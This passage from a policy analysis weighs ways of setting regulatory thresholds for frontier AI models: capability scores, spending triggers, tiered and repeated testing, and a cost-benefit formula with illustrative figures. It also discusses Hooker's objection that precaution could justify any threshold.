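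A trigger based on average test scores is better than a fixed compute threshold at catching small models that have become unusually capable, but an average can hide a dangerous skill. On an index of ten tests, a model that scores 95 on hacking and 40 on everything else averages 45.5, so it ranks below a model that scores 60 on all ten. A regulator worried about surprises should probably look at each model's highest score on a dangerous skill as well as its average.

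A fixed share also does not depend on how many models are dangerous. If developers release 1,000 models in a year, the top 5% is 50 models. The regulator examines 50 even if all of them are harmless, and if 200 are dangerous, it misses at least 150. A company could also fill several of the top places with slightly different versions of one model, pushing other companies' models out of the top 5%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and suggests that policymakers may want to regulate families of models, or their developers, instead of single models.

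One of Hooker's own examples does not fix the share of cases it covers. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, so the line moves with incomes but the number of people below it can rise or fall. Heim and Koessler mention a similar rule for compute, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. On Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 would have put this threshold at 5 × 10^25 operations in July 2025. A month later GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25, would have exceeded it but not a fixed threshold of 10^26. The moving threshold would still not have covered DeepSeek's R1, and a single unusually large training run would raise it for everyone else.

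### Counting users or money

The number of users shows how many people a failure would affect. It is a poor measure of what one malicious person could do with a model, and it is zero on the day of release. Bommasani thinks usage statistics could measure risk well but may be difficult to collect. A company can also use a powerful model only in-house, for example to trade on financial markets, so it has no outside users. User numbers are therefore more useful alongside compute, as Heim and Koessler suggest, so that rules cover widely used models as well as those that might have new abilities.

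Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates banks and insurers in a somewhat similar way, because their products change quickly and a failure in the company can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drugs change more slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

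A spending trigger has an advantage when new capabilities come from an unexpected source. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small reasoning model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. OpenAI was already spending billions on research, so a $1 billion spending threshold would have covered both o1-mini and GPT-5. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the next jump will come from pre-training, reinforcement learning or dozens of small models working together, as long as it happens at a company the law covers.

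Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the systems that monitor other models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company might have to report regularly on new dangerous abilities in any of its models, and separately before any decision likely to increase capabilities substantially. These reports wouldn't require anyone to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

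Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that there are so few frontier developers that evasion would probably be obvious. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this. They recommend making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

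Spending and revenue can also give different results. A start-up that spends $2 billion before it sells anything would meet the spending condition but not the revenue condition in California's SB 53. Spending is the better measure for catching surprises, because new capabilities come from research rather than sales.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, took a different view a few months before the Carnegie paper. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues called compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It also expected any fixed number to become obsolete and wanted legislators to make definitions easy to update.

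The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a rule that would cover all of a company's risky activities once it has trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a rule would have covered the same company's smaller reasoning models, but not a new company whose first important model used little compute. Adding the spending condition would cover more developers if meeting either condition were enough, and fewer if both were required. Requiring only one is better for handling surprises, because a developer would escape the rule only if it were below both limits.

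### Filters, tiers and repeated tests

Regulators can also prepare for surprises by setting a low compute threshold and testing the models above it. The share of dangerous models this procedure finds is the share above the threshold multiplied by the share of those that the tests detect. In the earlier example of an unknown danger level, a threshold of 10^25 covers a dangerous model 75% of the time. If tests detect 80% of the dangerous models they examine, the procedure finds 60%. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would raise that to 80%, but only if the tests stay as good. If the same evaluators have to divide their time among many more models and detect only half of the dangerous ones, the procedure finds 50%, less than it found with the higher threshold.

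Tiers reduce this problem. Developers of small models might only have to register them, developers of larger ones might run a cheap set of standard tests, and only the largest models, or those with worrying results, would get weeks of expert attention. It is important that test results can move a model up a tier, because otherwise a small model trained by a powerful new method would stay in the lowest one. Quickly exempting plainly harmless models would free evaluators to work on the others.

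A third design repeats the tests as compute grows. Testing at every fourfold increase from 10^25 operations means testing at 4 × 10^25, 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26. If additional compute produces an ability that the tests can detect, compute can grow at most fourfold before someone notices. The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so they would reach roughly one new test level a year.

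Suppose a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 90 days at a steady pace. It would reach the test at 10^25 on about day 6, the test at 4 × 10^25 on about day 22, and the next test only when it finishes. An ability that appears on day 23 could go unnoticed for more than two months. Testing at every doubling would add tests on days 11 and 45 and shorten the longest gap between tests to 45 days. A half-trained model also hasn't had its post-training, so testers would have to fine-tune it first to see what it might be able to do.

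Forecasts can cover part of the gap between tests. Only one of Snell and colleagues' four forecasts would have reached as far as the next test with a fourfold interval, but three would have with a twofold interval.

Testing at compute intervals can miss jumps that come from a new method. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition more than quadrupled, to 71%, during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as training the base model. Total compute therefore grew by a factor of about 1.2, far too little to require a new test under either schedule. Most improvements made after release also add too little compute to require one.

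Leading developers adopted test intervals in their early safety policies. According to Heim and Koessler, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used effective compute to decide when to test. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, so these intervals may not reflect current practice.

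The three-month rule is the more useful part for jumps that don't depend on compute, because it doesn't require measuring compute or efficiency. A new method could still go unnoticed for three months. A regulator could shorten that period by requiring a test before every major release or after every major change in training, whichever comes first, although someone would then have to define a major change.

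### How the cost of mistakes moves the number

The right threshold depends on what happens to a model that exceeds it. A duty is worth imposing if

p × q × H > c,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, q the chance that the duty prevents the harm if it is, H the cost of the harm, and c the cost of applying the duty to the model. Suppose that the harm would cost $10 billion, that a model trained with 10^26 operations has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and that this chance falls in proportion to compute. With invented costs for three duties, this gives:

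| Duty | Cost per model | Chance of preventing the harm | Worth it if the chance of danger exceeds | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10^23 |
| Evaluation | $1 million | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Licence | $100 million | 80% | 1 in 80 | about 1.3 × 10^26 |

The threshold for a licence is over a thousand times higher than the one for a notification. A licence costs much more in this example because it can delay a useful product for months, and most of the models it delays are harmless. If the harm would cost $100 billion, all three thresholds fall tenfold. A regulator who thinks that missing a dangerous model is far worse than reviewing a harmless one should therefore choose a lower threshold. These results assume that the chance of danger rises with compute. If it were the same for every model, each duty would apply either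 to all models or to none.

The actual thresholds do not follow this pattern. President Biden's order set a higher threshold than the EU's but imposed lighter duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something closer to a licence, under which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. It describes 10^26 as the emerging standard and says that only a few companies would be affected, once or twice a year. On the invented figures, 10^26 is about right for such a scheme but far too high for a notification requirement.

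But someone at the regulator has to read the notifications, and a notification that nobody reads prevents no harm. If the threshold is so low that thousands of models exceed it, q falls and the case for setting it that low weakens.

### Could precaution justify any number?

Hooker's complaint that governments never justified their numbers is also an objection to precaution. She accepts precautionary rules in public health and the environment, but only after governments have weighed the evidence. She cites a 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the regulator hadn't first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. Without a test like this, a government could defend a threshold of 10^20 as easily as one of 10^26 by saying that nobody has ruled out danger.

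The objection is sound under the formula, because if H can be arbitrarily large, p × q × H can exceed c for any chance of danger, however small. Supporters can reply, in line with Heim and Koessler, that light, reversible duties need less evidence than burdensome or permanent ones. An unnecessary notification creates some extra paperwork, but banning a useful model by mistake may keep it off the market for years.

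The reply works if the duty is a notification, and probably if it is a few weeks of evaluation. It doesn't fully answer Hooker, because numbers in laws are hard to reverse even when the duties are light. She notes that the American figure had great "signaling power" and probably influenced the debate in Europe. She adds that governments have few technical experts, so examining a harmless future model leaves them less time for models already in use.

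Counting harmless models is a slow way to gather the missing evidence. Suppose regulators test ten models above a threshold and find none dangerous. Even if the tests are perfect and every model is equally likely to be dangerous, the chance that a given model is dangerous could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Regulators would need to see about 240 models, all harmless, to show that the chance is below the 1 in 80 that justified a licence in the example. The few companies at the frontier would need many years to train that many.

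A better evidence test would measure how close each model came to a dangerous ability. If the best models fail every step of a ten-step procedure, regulators have more reason to raise the threshold than if the models complete nine. Regulators could publish in advance which results would make them raise, lower or abandon the threshold. California has part of such a process. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law when it recommends changes to the state's definitions. Matching other governments' thresholds would simplify the rules for companies, but it wouldn't supply the evidence Hooker asks for if those governments had chosen their thresholds without it.
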